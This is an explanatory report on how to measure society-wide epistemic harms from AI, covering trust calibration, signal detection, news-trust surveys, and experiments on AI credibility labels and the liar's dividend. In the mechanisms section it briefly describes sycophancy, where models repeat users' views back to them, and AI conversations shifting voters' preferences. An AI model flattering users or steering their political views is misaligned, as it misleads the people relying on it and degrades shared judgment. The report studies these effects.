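# Measuring population-level epistemic harms from AI beyond belief in falsehoods

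## What an epistemic harm is when nobody believes anything false

"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, including how people acquire it, check it and pass it on. Most of what anyone knows comes secondhand, from newspapers, schools, doctors, courts, friends and now chatbots. A society can therefore get worse at knowing things without its members becoming more gullible. They may stop listening to the sources that are usually right, or rely so heavily on one source that they all share its mistakes. A population-level epistemic harm is a decline in a society's capacity to find out, share and act on what is true, visible in groups and not only in individuals.

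Writers on AI have reached this idea in different ways. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, worried that public knowledge would become a by-product of machines that learn from the human past, and used journalism, content moderation and opinion polling as examples. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) focuses more on how faithfully institutions can take in what the public tells them. The broadest definition is in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a position paper by Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), which defines epistemic risks as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy.

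A population that loses epistemic capacity is harmed even if nobody yet believes anything false, just as a town that disbands its fire brigade has lost something even in a year without fires. Researchers who count only false beliefs will learn of the loss late.

### What the definition leaves out

False beliefs are the burnt houses. To count them, a pollster reads people a list of statements, some true and some false, and records how many of the false ones they accept. The count matters, and a good deal of epistemic harm probably ends up in it. But it covers only the statements that somebody thought to put on the list. It can also fall for a bad reason, since people who have begun to doubt everything will reject the false statements along with the true ones. (Signal detection, a method from psychology, separates that blanket doubt from real skill at telling the two apart.)

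Testers measure a model's error rate by asking it questions and counting the wrong answers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent falsehoods that researchers call hallucinations, and *New sources of inaccuracy* treats these as different in kind from human misinformation. How a 5% error rate affects a population depends on things outside the model, such as whether people all use the same assistant. Neighbours can catch one another's mistakes if people use fifty assistants that each get a different 5% of questions wrong, but not if everyone uses the same assistant and is wrong about the same 5%.

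A lower error rate could even make matters worse, according to a theoretical model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances, and each makes the other more useful. People who work to understand their own case also add a little to general knowledge as a side effect. AI agents that give good personal advice save people this work, so everyone decides better today but adds less to general knowledge. If people cut their effort readily enough and the advice is more accurate than a certain threshold, general knowledge eventually vanishes while the personal advice stays good.

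That result comes from a model and uses no data. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises five objections to it, including that the model rules out AI producing general knowledge itself and that nobody has measured how readily people cut their effort. The missing measurement is the more serious problem for forecasting, because the collapse happens only if people cut their effort readily enough. The model still shows that individual decisions can improve while the store of shared knowledge shrinks.

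A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may never learn to write one. This harms the student, but societies can absorb many such losses. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) points out that when people handed memory and calculation to tools in the past, the usual outcome was a new division of mental labour, with no general decline. A country can manage with citizens who cannot read a balance sheet, so long as it has auditors. The loss of a skill becomes a population-level harm when nearly everyone loses it at once, or when the specialists others rely on lose it.

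### Four harms and one flat line

Suppose a town council reads residents the same ten false statements about local affairs every year, and each year the average resident accepts two. Any of the following could happen from one year to the next without changing that average.

- The town has two news sites. One gets 95% of its stories right and the other 60%. In the first year 70% of residents trust the better site and 30% trust the worse one; a year later each has the trust of 50%. Average trust in the two sites is 50% both times. Trust calibration, the match between how far people trust sources and how reliable those sources are, has collapsed. Residents will feel it when the weaker site gets something important wrong.
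- A third of residents stop following the news. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a name for one route to this, "epistemic learned helplessness": people give up on finding the truth because checking has become too hard. These residents pick up no new falsehoods. They also miss the notice about boiling their tap water.
- Eighty per cent of residents think the new bridge is safe, and it is. In the first year they had got there by separate routes, such as the engineers' report, a cousin in construction or a public meeting. A year later they have all asked the same chatbot. The 80% is now worth little more than the chatbot's one opinion, and if the chatbot is wrong about the next bridge, few people will have independent grounds to object.
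- Four residents guess how far the river will rise. The true answer is 100 centimetres. Working alone they guess 60, 70, 130 and 140, and the average is exactly right. With help from the same assistant they guess 110, 110, 120 and 120. Every one of them is now closer to the truth, and their average is off by 15.

These numbers are invented and chosen to give a neat result, so the example shows only that such harm is possible. In a real town, some of the damage would eventually raise the count of false beliefs, but the practical difficulty is how long that would take.

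### A change is not yet a harm

Calling those four changes harms required a judgment that surveys can't provide. Suppose trust in a health ministry falls from 60% to 40%. That is harmful if the ministry has been honest and competent, but justified if it has been hiding test results. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) makes a similar point about AI-written text. Training models to be more accurate and less toxic may narrow the range of things they will write. According to the paper, this sameness is a problem only when it threatens the diversity of what people can come to know.

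Every measure of epistemic harm needs a standard for judging whether a change is harmful. The standard could be accuracy (whether judgments are closer to the truth), deserved trust (whether people rely on sources in proportion to their reliability), independence (whether people reached their views by separate routes), or participation (whether people take part in working out what their society believes and does). These standards can conflict. When a crowd of poor guessers starts copying one good source, accuracy goes up and independence goes down, and someone has to decide which matters more in that case.

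People disagree about what counts as an epistemic harm when nobody believes anything false, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between a belief justified because it came from a process that reliably delivers truths and one justified because the believer understands why it is true. Hila thinks a collective needs both kinds of justification to be rational. Someone who cares only about reliability will see little wrong with a town that gets every answer from one excellent chatbot, while someone who cares about understanding will think the town has lost most of what matters. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) firmly favors understanding. It describes the harm as "what sounds right" replacing the weighing of evidence, whether or not the answer is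 true.

People disagree about the value of participation according to their theory of democracy. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that if AI produces a consensus without people deliberating, they miss the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and binding. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, argues that the truth-related risks of language models are also risks to democracy, and that this argument is strongest under theories that ask more of democracy than the minimum. Someone who thinks democracy needs only fair elections has less reason for concern.

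Accuracy is the least disputed of the four, though researchers can score it only where they know the right answer. Part of the case for accuracy also supports independence, because even people who put no value on thinking for oneself have reason to want some citizens who would notice when a shared source is wrong. Participation has no such support, and whether a contented person who ignores the news has been harmed will remain a question of values.

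### Reading a survey

Most evidence about these measures comes from surveys, and a handful of terms recur.

- A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time. Example: a pollster asks 1,000 new adults every January whether they trust newspapers, and the share falls from 36% to 30%.
- A panel follows the same people over time. Example: the pollster goes back to the same 1,000 adults and finds that most of the fall came from those who took up chatbots that year.
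- In a natural experiment, accident, geography or timing exposes some people and not others to a change, as a trial would. Example: a company releases a chatbot update in one country three months before the country next door, and researchers compare the two.
- An effect size in standard deviations expresses a change relative to how much people differ anyway. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Example: if trust on a ten-point scale averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a fall to 4.8 is an effect of 0.1.
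- A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two things go together. Example: if the people who use chatbots most also tend to score lowest on a reasoning test, the correlation is negative.

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is tiny for one person. It would move someone in the middle of the original distribution down to about the 46th percentile. Across a whole country, it may still be worth knowing about. With 1,000 people in each of two samples, though, a difference of up to about four percentage points can easily arise from chance in who was sampled.

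Establishing cause is a larger problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a much-cited study by Gerlich, which found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking and that offloading mental work to a tool statistically accounted for part of the link. But Gerlich surveyed people only once and relied on their own reports of how much they used AI. The finding is equally consistent with AI weakening thinking and with people who already disliked hard thinking adopting AI faster.

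*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares short laboratory tests of AI's influence to studying diet by measuring a single meal. These tests reveal mechanisms but miss the effects of years of use. To measure those effects, researchers need long-running panels and natural experiments based on changes in policy or model versions. Some of the trends also started before chatbots existed. The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *The actual epistemic crisis*, calls AI's assault on reality an "opportunistic infection", the sort that takes hold in a body already weakened by something else. This is commentary without measurements, but it is a fair warning against attributing any fall in trust since 2022 to AI.

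### Three mechanisms and the marks they should leave

Yang and colleagues name three main ways AI could cause epistemic decline across a society: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. If these work as described, each should have somewhat different effects.

Persuasion can be deliberate, as in political manipulation, or accidental, as in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A deliberate campaign should shift the belief aggregate (a single figure, such as a mean or a majority, that summarizes many people's judgments) on the topics it targets and hardly at all on others. It need not reduce discernment, people's ability to tell true items from false ones, unless it pushes falsehoods. By contrast, if sycophantic models repeat the views of people on both sides back to them, the two sides may move further apart while the average stays the same.

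Bai and colleagues showed experimentally that conversations with AI can change voters' preferences on contested issues, a result that *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites with some alarm. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts little effect on politics at large, because most people will go on consuming little political news and durable shifts in public opinion are hard to produce. Both can be right, since public opinion may not shift if few people have such conversations or the effect wears off. A panel study could check this by recording which people talked to which AI systems and asking about their preferences again months later.

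Offloading should show up first in how people respond when they don't know something. The best evidence comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants could always decline to answer the questions, which were difficult and designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. When AI was available, almost nobody declined, whether they had requested the advice or received it automatically. Compared with people without AI, they answered more questions, were right about a third as often, and were nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors restored some of their caution, but far from all of it.

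The drop in accuracy results largely from the study's design and doesn't estimate the effect of everyday use, where the advice is often right. The disappearance of "I don't know" answers is the finding worth applying to surveys. Pollsters could track the share of these answers each year, alongside confidence and accuracy. But a decline in them could be mistaken for a sign that the public is better informed.

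People can also let an AI form their beliefs for them. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets out three conditions for this: the person adopts the belief because of what the AI told them, then acts or reasons on it, and then keeps it over time and in other settings. Someone who endorses a policy mainly because a chatbot did, and sticks with that view, meets these conditions, but someone who asks the chatbot to collect the arguments and then decides for themselves does not. The paper is conceptual and has no data, but it observes that most users rely on a few models, so an update to one of them could push a great many people's beliefs the same way. A measurable sign of this would be a rise in error correlation, the degree to which different people are wrong on the same questions in the same direction.

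Feedback loops arise because AI-written text becomes part of what people read and write, and that material then trains later models. AI systems also use each other's output. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI that reports news which other AI systems then take in and spread. Yang and colleagues hold that such loops already make ideas more alike and may later split people into separate camps. Growing sameness should reduce the spread of views and the effective number of judgments, which is how many independent judgments a crowd with correlated errors is worth. Splitting should widen the gaps between groups while making each group more uniform. Because these effects can offset each other, a single measure of diversity for the whole population could stay level while both occurred.

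The evidence so far for a homogenising effect is modest. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes an analysis of actual GPT use in which diversity dropped suddenly, and stayed down, after new model releases, although it rose in some other periods. It also reports a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer of 61 effect sizes from 19 studies, which found a small homogenising effect, stronger on narrowly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Even a small effect deserves attention, because a slight bias that everyone shares doesn't cancel out in a large group the way people's separate errors largely do. Theory doesn't firmly predict the direction of the effect. In the mathematical model in *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), the feedback loop between people and AI can lead to improvement, a steady state or decline, depending on how heavily people depend on AI.

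Yang and colleagues also expect the mechanisms to reinforce one another. Someone who no longer leaves a question at "I don't know" is presumably easier to persuade, and people who have been persuaded write some of the text used to train the next model. So a rise in error correlation could come from any or all of the three mechanisms.

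## Trust: its level, its spread and whether it is deserved

In the town with two news sites, average trust stayed at 50% while residents moved from the accurate site to the careless one. A pollster who asked whether they trusted "the news" would have missed the shift. Most trust polls ask roughly that question, and most headlines about them give only the average. Two more figures are needed, one for how much people's trust varies and one for whether they trust the right things.

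### Level, dispersion and calibration

Suppose a pollster asks N people to score their trust in news from 0 to 100, and their scores are t₁, …, t_N.

- Trust level is the average trust a population reports in a source or institution: L = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N. If people can only answer yes or no, L is the share who say yes.
- Trust dispersion is how widely trust spreads around that average. Across individuals the usual measure is the standard deviation, D = √[((t₁ − L)² + … + (t_N − L)²) / N]. Between two groups, such as parties or age bands, the simplest measure is the gap between their levels, G = L_A − L_B.
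- Trust calibration, the match between trust and reliability, can be written as C = (average trust in reliable sources) − (average trust in unreliable sources). With many sources, a researcher can instead take the correlation r between each source's trust score and its reliability.

The table shows four invented populations. Each has the same two outlets, one that gets 95% of its stories right and one that gets 60% right. D here uses each person's average score for the two outlets.

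| Population | Trust in the accurate outlet | Trust in the careless outlet | L | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | everyone 50 | everyone 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Split | half 90, half 10 | the same people 90, the same people 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Choosy | everyone 65 | everyone 15 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Two camps | half 90, half 10 | the first half 10, the second half 90 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The lukewarm and split populations have the same mean, but everyone in the split population is exactly 40 points from it. If the lukewarm population became the choosy one, newspapers would report that trust had fallen by ten points, even though people would be far better at knowing whom to listen to. In the population with two camps, each person's scores average 50, so a question about news in general would show no disagreement. But calibration is +80 in one camp and −80 in the other, which a pollster would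 discover only by asking about each outlet separately.

The two calibration formulas can also give conflicting results. If people gave three outlets trust scores of 3, 2 and 1 out of 100, in the right order of reliability, r would be close to 1, but nobody would act on a report from any of them. C would be tiny, since it can never exceed the trust people place in the reliable sources. A general collapse of trust therefore pushes C towards zero even among people who still rank sources well, so it's worth computing both.

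Engineers developed the idea of calibrated trust for operators of automated machinery, who had to decide when to rely on their tools. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces this history and gives the stricter definition that came out of it, in which trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A correlation between trust and trustworthiness can't show this, because someone may trust a good newspaper only because their parents read it, and would have trusted a bad one for the same reason. The usual test is to change how reliable a tool is and see whether people rely on it more or less. Experimenters can do this quickly with an AI tool, but they can't change the reliability of a national broadcaster and have to wait for an event such as a scandal.

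### The Digital News Report

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, runs the largest regular survey of trust in news. For the 2026 edition, the polling company YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, which hold more than half the world's population. The university's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37% of respondents trust the news, the lowest figure since the institute began measuring in 2015, and that trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%, although people trust chatbot answers much less than they trust news.

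DW, the German broadcaster, reported that trust fell by at least three points in each of those 29 markets, and quoted the lead author, Jim Egan, as saying, "Data shouldn't move that much in a year." With roughly 2,000 people per market, chance can produce a difference of about three points between two years, so a three-point fall in any single country is weak evidence of a real change. But chance would produce falls that large in only one or two of the 48 markets, so the overall pattern reflects a change in either trust or the kind of person who joins an online panel.

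Trust in news varies widely between countries. In Greece it is 18%, down four points in a year, according to iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism organisation. PhilSTAR Life's *Filipinos' trust in news lowest among 48 nations in 2026* (2026) reports 52% for Hong Kong, the highest of the 11 Asia-Pacific markets, and 47% for Thailand, even after a fall of eight points. Its headline is wrong, because the Philippines had the steepest fall in trust, not the lowest level. A map of Europe on the chart site Voronoi shows Finland at 67% and Greece at 22%. The Greek figure matches the 2025 level implied by iMEdD Lab's numbers, so the range in 2025 was at least 45 points.

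The spread of trust within a country is harder to get from the headline figure, because the standard deviation of yes-or-no answers depends only on the share p who say yes: D = √(p(1 − p)). If 37% say yes, it is 48 percentage points. Measuring spread separately requires either the full range of answers on a scale or a breakdown by group.

### Party and age in the United States

The polling company Gallup publishes such breakdowns for the United States. It asks how far people trust newspapers, television and radio to give full, accurate and fair reports, and counts those who pick one of the top two answers, "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Gallup's 2024 poll, Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* from 2025, and the 2026 figures that Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, reported for the news site Axios give this run:

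| Year | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 31% | 54% | 27% | 12% | 42 points |
| 2025 | 28% | 51% | 27% | 8% | 43 points |
| 2026 | 33% | 50% | 31% | 22% | 28 points |

The 2026 rise came almost entirely from people who were not Democrats. Gallup's own write-up also attributes it mainly to Republicans (Saad, 2026, *U.S. Media Trust*). If the samples were of about 1,000 people, as is usual for this kind of poll, a five-point rise is barely larger than chance alone would produce. But a Pew Research Center survey also found that trust in national and local news had risen across parties and age groups, while trust in social media was flat (Eddy, 2026, *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen in the Past Year*).

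In the earlier recovery of 2018, overall trust reached 45%, its highest of the past decade, and trust among Democrats reached 76%. Trust among Republicans had not been above 21% since 2015, so the gap between the parties was at least 55 points. Trust also rose in 2026, but by then the gap had roughly halved, a difference that the overall level doesn't show.

The yes-or-no formula is misleading here. It shows individual dispersion rising slightly, from 45 points in 2025 to 47 in 2026, even though the parties came much closer together that year. Dispersion rose only because 33% is closer to an even split than 28%. The gap between groups is the better measure for American data of this kind.

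Differences between age groups emerged more slowly. In the early 2000s, just over 50% of each of Gallup's four age groups trusted the media. In the polls from 2023 to 2025, which Gallup pooled to get larger samples, 43% of people aged 65 and over trusted the media, and no younger group exceeded 28%. Trust fell while its dispersion rose. Most of the generational divide is among Democrats, whose trust ranges from 38% in the youngest group to 69% in the oldest. Trust among Republicans ranges only from 6% to 17%, and levels that low leave little room for differences between age groups.

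These figures don't measure calibration, though one gives a hint about it. Republican trust rose from 8% to 22% in twelve months. American newspapers and broadcasters are very unlikely to have become that much more accurate in that time, so most of the rise probably reflects something other than reliability. The same reasoning applies to sudden falls.

### What AI credibility labels do to trust

Gallup's question covers newspapers, television and radio, so if people moved their trust from these to a chatbot, Gallup would record only a fall in trust. The effect on the other two measures depends on how people respond when an AI system rates a story as credible. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) tested this on 1,000 people.

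Each participant rated 21 political headlines from 0 to 10, once for accuracy and once for how likely they were to share the story. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The first saw no labels. The second saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies the political lean of news coverage, and the third saw those labels reversed. The fourth saw ChatGPT's rating of each headline as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. Each headline also carried invented counts of likes, shares and comments, set at random to none, low, medium or high.

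The counts of likes and shares made no detectable difference. The labels did, but the paper's title overstates its results. Ground News labels raised accuracy ratings the most, with ChatGPT close behind. ChatGPT raised willingness to share the most, and it influenced participants across party lines. Ground News labels were effective when they suited a participant's politics and much less so when they didn't, and they made conservatives less willing to share. People given ChatGPT's verdicts followed them closely, rating headlines it marked accurate highest and those it marked inaccurate lowest, but liberals reacted more strongly to a negative verdict than conservatives did.

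The effect on the spread of trust is the clearest. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans score a story, with Democrats giving it 80 and Republicans 20. The gap is 60 points and the standard deviation is 30. Both groups then see the same verdict from the same assistant and settle on 60. Average trust has risen by ten points, and the gap and standard deviation have both fallen to zero, so either measure of spread would show that polarisation had disappeared.

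Calibration could have improved or worsened. Both groups' trust in stories is now only as good as the assistant's verdicts. If those verdicts are right more often than party loyalty was, C goes up for everyone. If the assistant is wrong about some kind of story, it misleads Democrats and Republicans alike, and the partisans who would have objected no longer do. Hoq and colleagues did not report whether participants' ratings came closer to the truth, so we can't tell from their experiment which of these happened. Some of the change looks like credulity, since every kind of label raised average accuracy ratings, apparently including the deliberately reversed ones.

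Reported trust may also be a poor guide to how far people rely on AI. Respondents to the Digital News Report say they trust chatbots less than news, but chatbot use is growing, and participants in the experiment changed their ratings when ChatGPT offered an unsolicited verdict. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that researchers treat trust and reliance as different ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often a person follows a system's predictions. Studies of chatbots would do better to measure them separately, by asking people how much they trust the answers and recording whether they check them.

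### Whether falling trust is a harm

People who consider low trust a harm can argue that reliable sources are of little use to those who don't trust them. A health agency that 20% of people trust can't get a warning about tap water to the other 80%, however good its laboratory. Trust is also low nearly everywhere at once. *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) describes a summer 2026 poll in which no source of information had the strong trust of more than 27% of Americans, with public broadcasting ranked highest. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) found average confidence in national institutions below 30% for the fifth year running. So people who give up on the news are not obviously moving to a better authority. Lost trust is also slow to return. In Gallup's series, a majority of Americans last trusted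 the media in 2003.

However, distrust may be justified. iMEdD Lab reports that Greeks overwhelmingly believe political and business interests put pressure on their media, and if they are right, Greece's 18% trust level is reasonable. Hong Kong's 52% is less reassuring given that the authorities forced *Apple Daily*, its main pro-democracy newspaper, to close in 2021. Likewise, approval of governments fell as 3G mobile internet spread, perhaps partly because citizens were learning what their governments were doing.

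High trust can also reflect gullibility. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) asked people to rate true and AI-written false stories about South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). Across all the stories, South Africans gave an average rating of 3.45 and people from elsewhere 3.04. South Africans did better on the true stories and worse on the fake ones, as would be expected if they were simply readier to believe. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that people with more trust in the news media also placed more trust in the experiment's articles, which contained disinformation narratives. Both results concern trust in single articles rather than outlets, but they show that higher trust is not necessarily better.

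The two sides mostly disagree about which sources lost trust. Suppose a country's trust scores are 60 for reliable outlets and 50 for unreliable ones, so the average (L) is 55 and the gap (C) is 10. Some years later L has fallen to 35, and the headline is the same whichever outlets lost more trust. If the scores are now 50 and 20, C has risen to 30 and the public has become wiser. If they are 30 and 40, C is −10 and the public is worse off, because it trusts unreliable outlets more than reliable ones.

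To tell these apart, a pollster would need to ask about trust in each outlet every year and compare the answers with independent ratings of the outlets. Few such data exist. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) comes close with a measure of behaviour, the share of news consumption in each of 77 countries that goes to outlets of low or mixed credibility. That share was higher where a few owners dominated the news, but the link disappeared once the paper controlled for national income, because richer countries have both less concentrated media and less demand for poor sources. On trust itself, the paper had figures for 48 countries from a single year and found no robust link with concentration. One year's figures can't show whether trust changes as reliability does.

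Until such data exist, the breadth of the 2026 fall is some evidence for the pessimists, since it is hard to believe that journalism got noticeably worse, and so deserved less trust, in 29 markets in the same twelve months. But Egan says that people largely still trust the providers they know best, so some of the fall may be in trust in "the news" in general. An experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* points the same way. Reminding them how hard it is to spot AI images lowered their trust in news but led them to visit the paper's site more often. Continued trust in familiar providers is reassuring only where those providers are also good.

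### Pluralism or breakdown

Some also defend a wide spread of trust, because a society where some people read every source with suspicion will catch errors that a uniformly trusting one misses. People also have different interests, so a trade unionist and a banker can reasonably give a business newspaper different trust scores. On this view, a standard deviation of zero is more worrying than a large one, particularly if people reached it by consulting the same assistant.

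The opposite reading is that trust now depends on which side people are on. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) uses the term "epistemic populism", from the sociologists Harambam and Aupers, for a state in which credentials count against a source. If newspapers, the government and universities all agree on something, a person in this state takes the agreement as a reason to doubt it. Each fact-check then pushes them further from the truth. When the institutions are reliable, such a person's calibration is below zero, which is worse than having no view of sources at all.

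D and G don't distinguish the two conditions, but calibration within each group does. Suppose one party scores reliable outlets 80 and unreliable ones 50, and the other scores them 40 and 10. The parties' overall trust differs by 40 points, but C is 30 in both because they agree on which outlets deserve more trust. They can therefore still settle an argument by turning to a newspaper that both consider more trustworthy. If the warier party's scores were 10 and 40, the gap in overall trust would be the same, but its C would be −30 and the parties would have no such newspaper to turn to.

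The American evidence is mixed on which case applies. A 43-point gap that shrinks to 28 in a year looks more like politics than like two settled judgments of the press. In the experiment by Hoq and colleagues, people discounted Ground News labels that didn't suit them, as the breakdown reading predicts. But other results from the experiment don't fit purely tribal trust. Liberals and conservatives both gave their highest accuracy ratings to politically neutral headlines, above those from their own side, and moderates favoured headlines that matched their politics more than either group did.

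## Doubt about what is real

People who have decided which newspapers to trust still have to judge whether each story, photograph and recording they see on their phones is real. They can get worse at this by becoming more skeptical. If most of the reports they see are true, rejecting more of both the true and the false ones can make them wrong more often.

### Skill and leaning

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed partly for radar operators, separates skill at telling true from false from a general readiness to believe. A radar operator can catch every enemy aircraft by reporting every blip on the screen, so the number of aircraft caught is no measure of skill unless one also counts the flocks of birds reported as aircraft. For news, the two counts are:

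- The hit rate, H, is the share of true items that a person accepts.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false items that the person accepts.

The theory assumes that each item seems more or less plausible to a person, that true items seem more plausible on average, and that the person accepts anything above some threshold. Discernment, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is the distance between the average plausibility of true items and that of false ones. Response bias, c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between those averages. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.3) is −0.52. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The value of c is positive when a person leans towards rejecting items and negative when they lean towards accepting them.

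Suppose a hoax video of the mayor spreads through a town and the council warns everyone about fakes. Before the warning, residents accepted 70% of true items and 30% of false ones. Afterwards they accept 60% of true items and 20% of false ones. Belief in falsehoods has fallen by a third, but residents are hardly any better at telling true from false (d′ rises from 1.05 to 1.10). They have mostly become more reluctant to believe anything (c rises from 0 to 0.29).

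Now suppose that 95 of every 100 items residents see are true. Before the warning, they judged 70 of the 100 correctly. After it, they accept 57 of the true items and reject 4 of the 5 false ones, so they judge 61 correctly. On average, each resident now rejects 9.5 more true items and 0.5 more false ones per 100.

### Experiments with warnings

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested the usual remedies for false news on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two mock Facebook posts. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news or bias, or news coverage about misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

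In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician or outlet responsible lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points on the study's scale and ratings of true claims by 0.11. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered ratings of false claims by 0.14 and of true claims by 0.13, so it made people more sceptical of both by about the same amount. In Poland, most of the interventions also made people more sceptical of true claims. None had a detectable effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger.

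Hoes and colleagues measured discernment by subtracting the average rating of false claims from that of true ones, a simpler measure related to d′. Only the fact-checks in the United States improved discernment, and ordinary coverage of misinformation made it worse in Poland. A week after a single exposure, both the extra scepticism and the improvement in discernment had disappeared among the American participants. People who see such warnings every day might respond differently, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

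Warnings about AI had a similar but weaker effect in an experiment at the University of Amsterdam. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched a video on how the same tools could produce a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes, and the third watched no video. Neither video gave tips for recognising AI-made material. Participants then looked at eight news items, four real and four AI-made and false, and decided whether each event had happened.

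People who had watched the video about fake news called more items fake, whether or not the items were fake. Their odds of calling an item fake were 1.16 times those of the group that saw no video, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. Their discernment did not improve (0.14, against 0.12 without a video), and both figures are close to guessing. Response bias, with its sign reversed to match the formula above, was 0.22 against 0.07, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that warnings make people more doubtful, but none that warnings improve their judgment. Many viewers of the fake-news video commented that they were scared or no longer knew what to believe.

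Participants in *Echoes of Doubt* were slightly inclined to call news fake even without a video. Tulin and colleagues suggest that years of public warnings may have produced this tendency, although a single survey can't show its cause.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit dishonest people get when the public knows that fakes exist and so might believe real evidence is fake. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks about self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a real person).

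Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, measured the benefit in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made offensive remarks. Some read a transcript and others watched the video. In four experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, in a statement the researchers wrote. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and another blamed political opponents.

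The lie worked against written reports. The appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people unwilling to support the politician fell from 44% to about 33%. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. The lie mostly failed against video. The appeal to uncertainty had no effect in either of the two experiments that used video, and the attack on opponents worked only in the second, where it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

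The video result is somewhat reassuring, but it is old. Schiff and colleagues had expected the lie to work less well against video because people think video is harder to fake than text, and they collected their last data in November 2022, before the public could make realistic video from a typed description. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. That may be why the lie worked once in the later experiment, though that experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high. Video could easily offer less protection in a repeat today.

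It is also unclear how much of the dividend depends on fakes. Calling a scandal misinformation won politicians more support than apologising, but not detectably more than simply denying it, and politicians denied things long before AI. The lie also did not work only by making people doubt the scandal. Belief that the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35% in the final experiment, where the question was clearest, but earlier experiments found no reliable drop. Trust in the media was no lower after the lie than when the politician stayed silent. A fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain in support in the one experiment that tested it, although the gain there was only 0.08.

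The size of the dividend should depend on what share of recordings people believe are fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a probability calculation. Suppose a voter thinks that 10 of every 100 damaging recordings of politicians are fake, and nothing about a particular recording shows whether it is real. If the politician says it is fake, there is a 10% chance that this is true, as far as the voter can tell. Exaggerated warnings help liars as much as actual fakes do, because the calculation depends on how many fakes the voter believes there are.

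The same calculation shows a side effect of digital signatures, which let a camera or broadcaster mark a recording in a way that forgers can't copy. If 72 of the 90 genuine recordings are signed, nobody can plausibly deny those. But 10 of the 28 unsigned recordings are fake, so the chance that an unsigned one is fake rises from 10% to 36%. A protester who films police violence on an old phone that can't sign recordings would be easier to dismiss.

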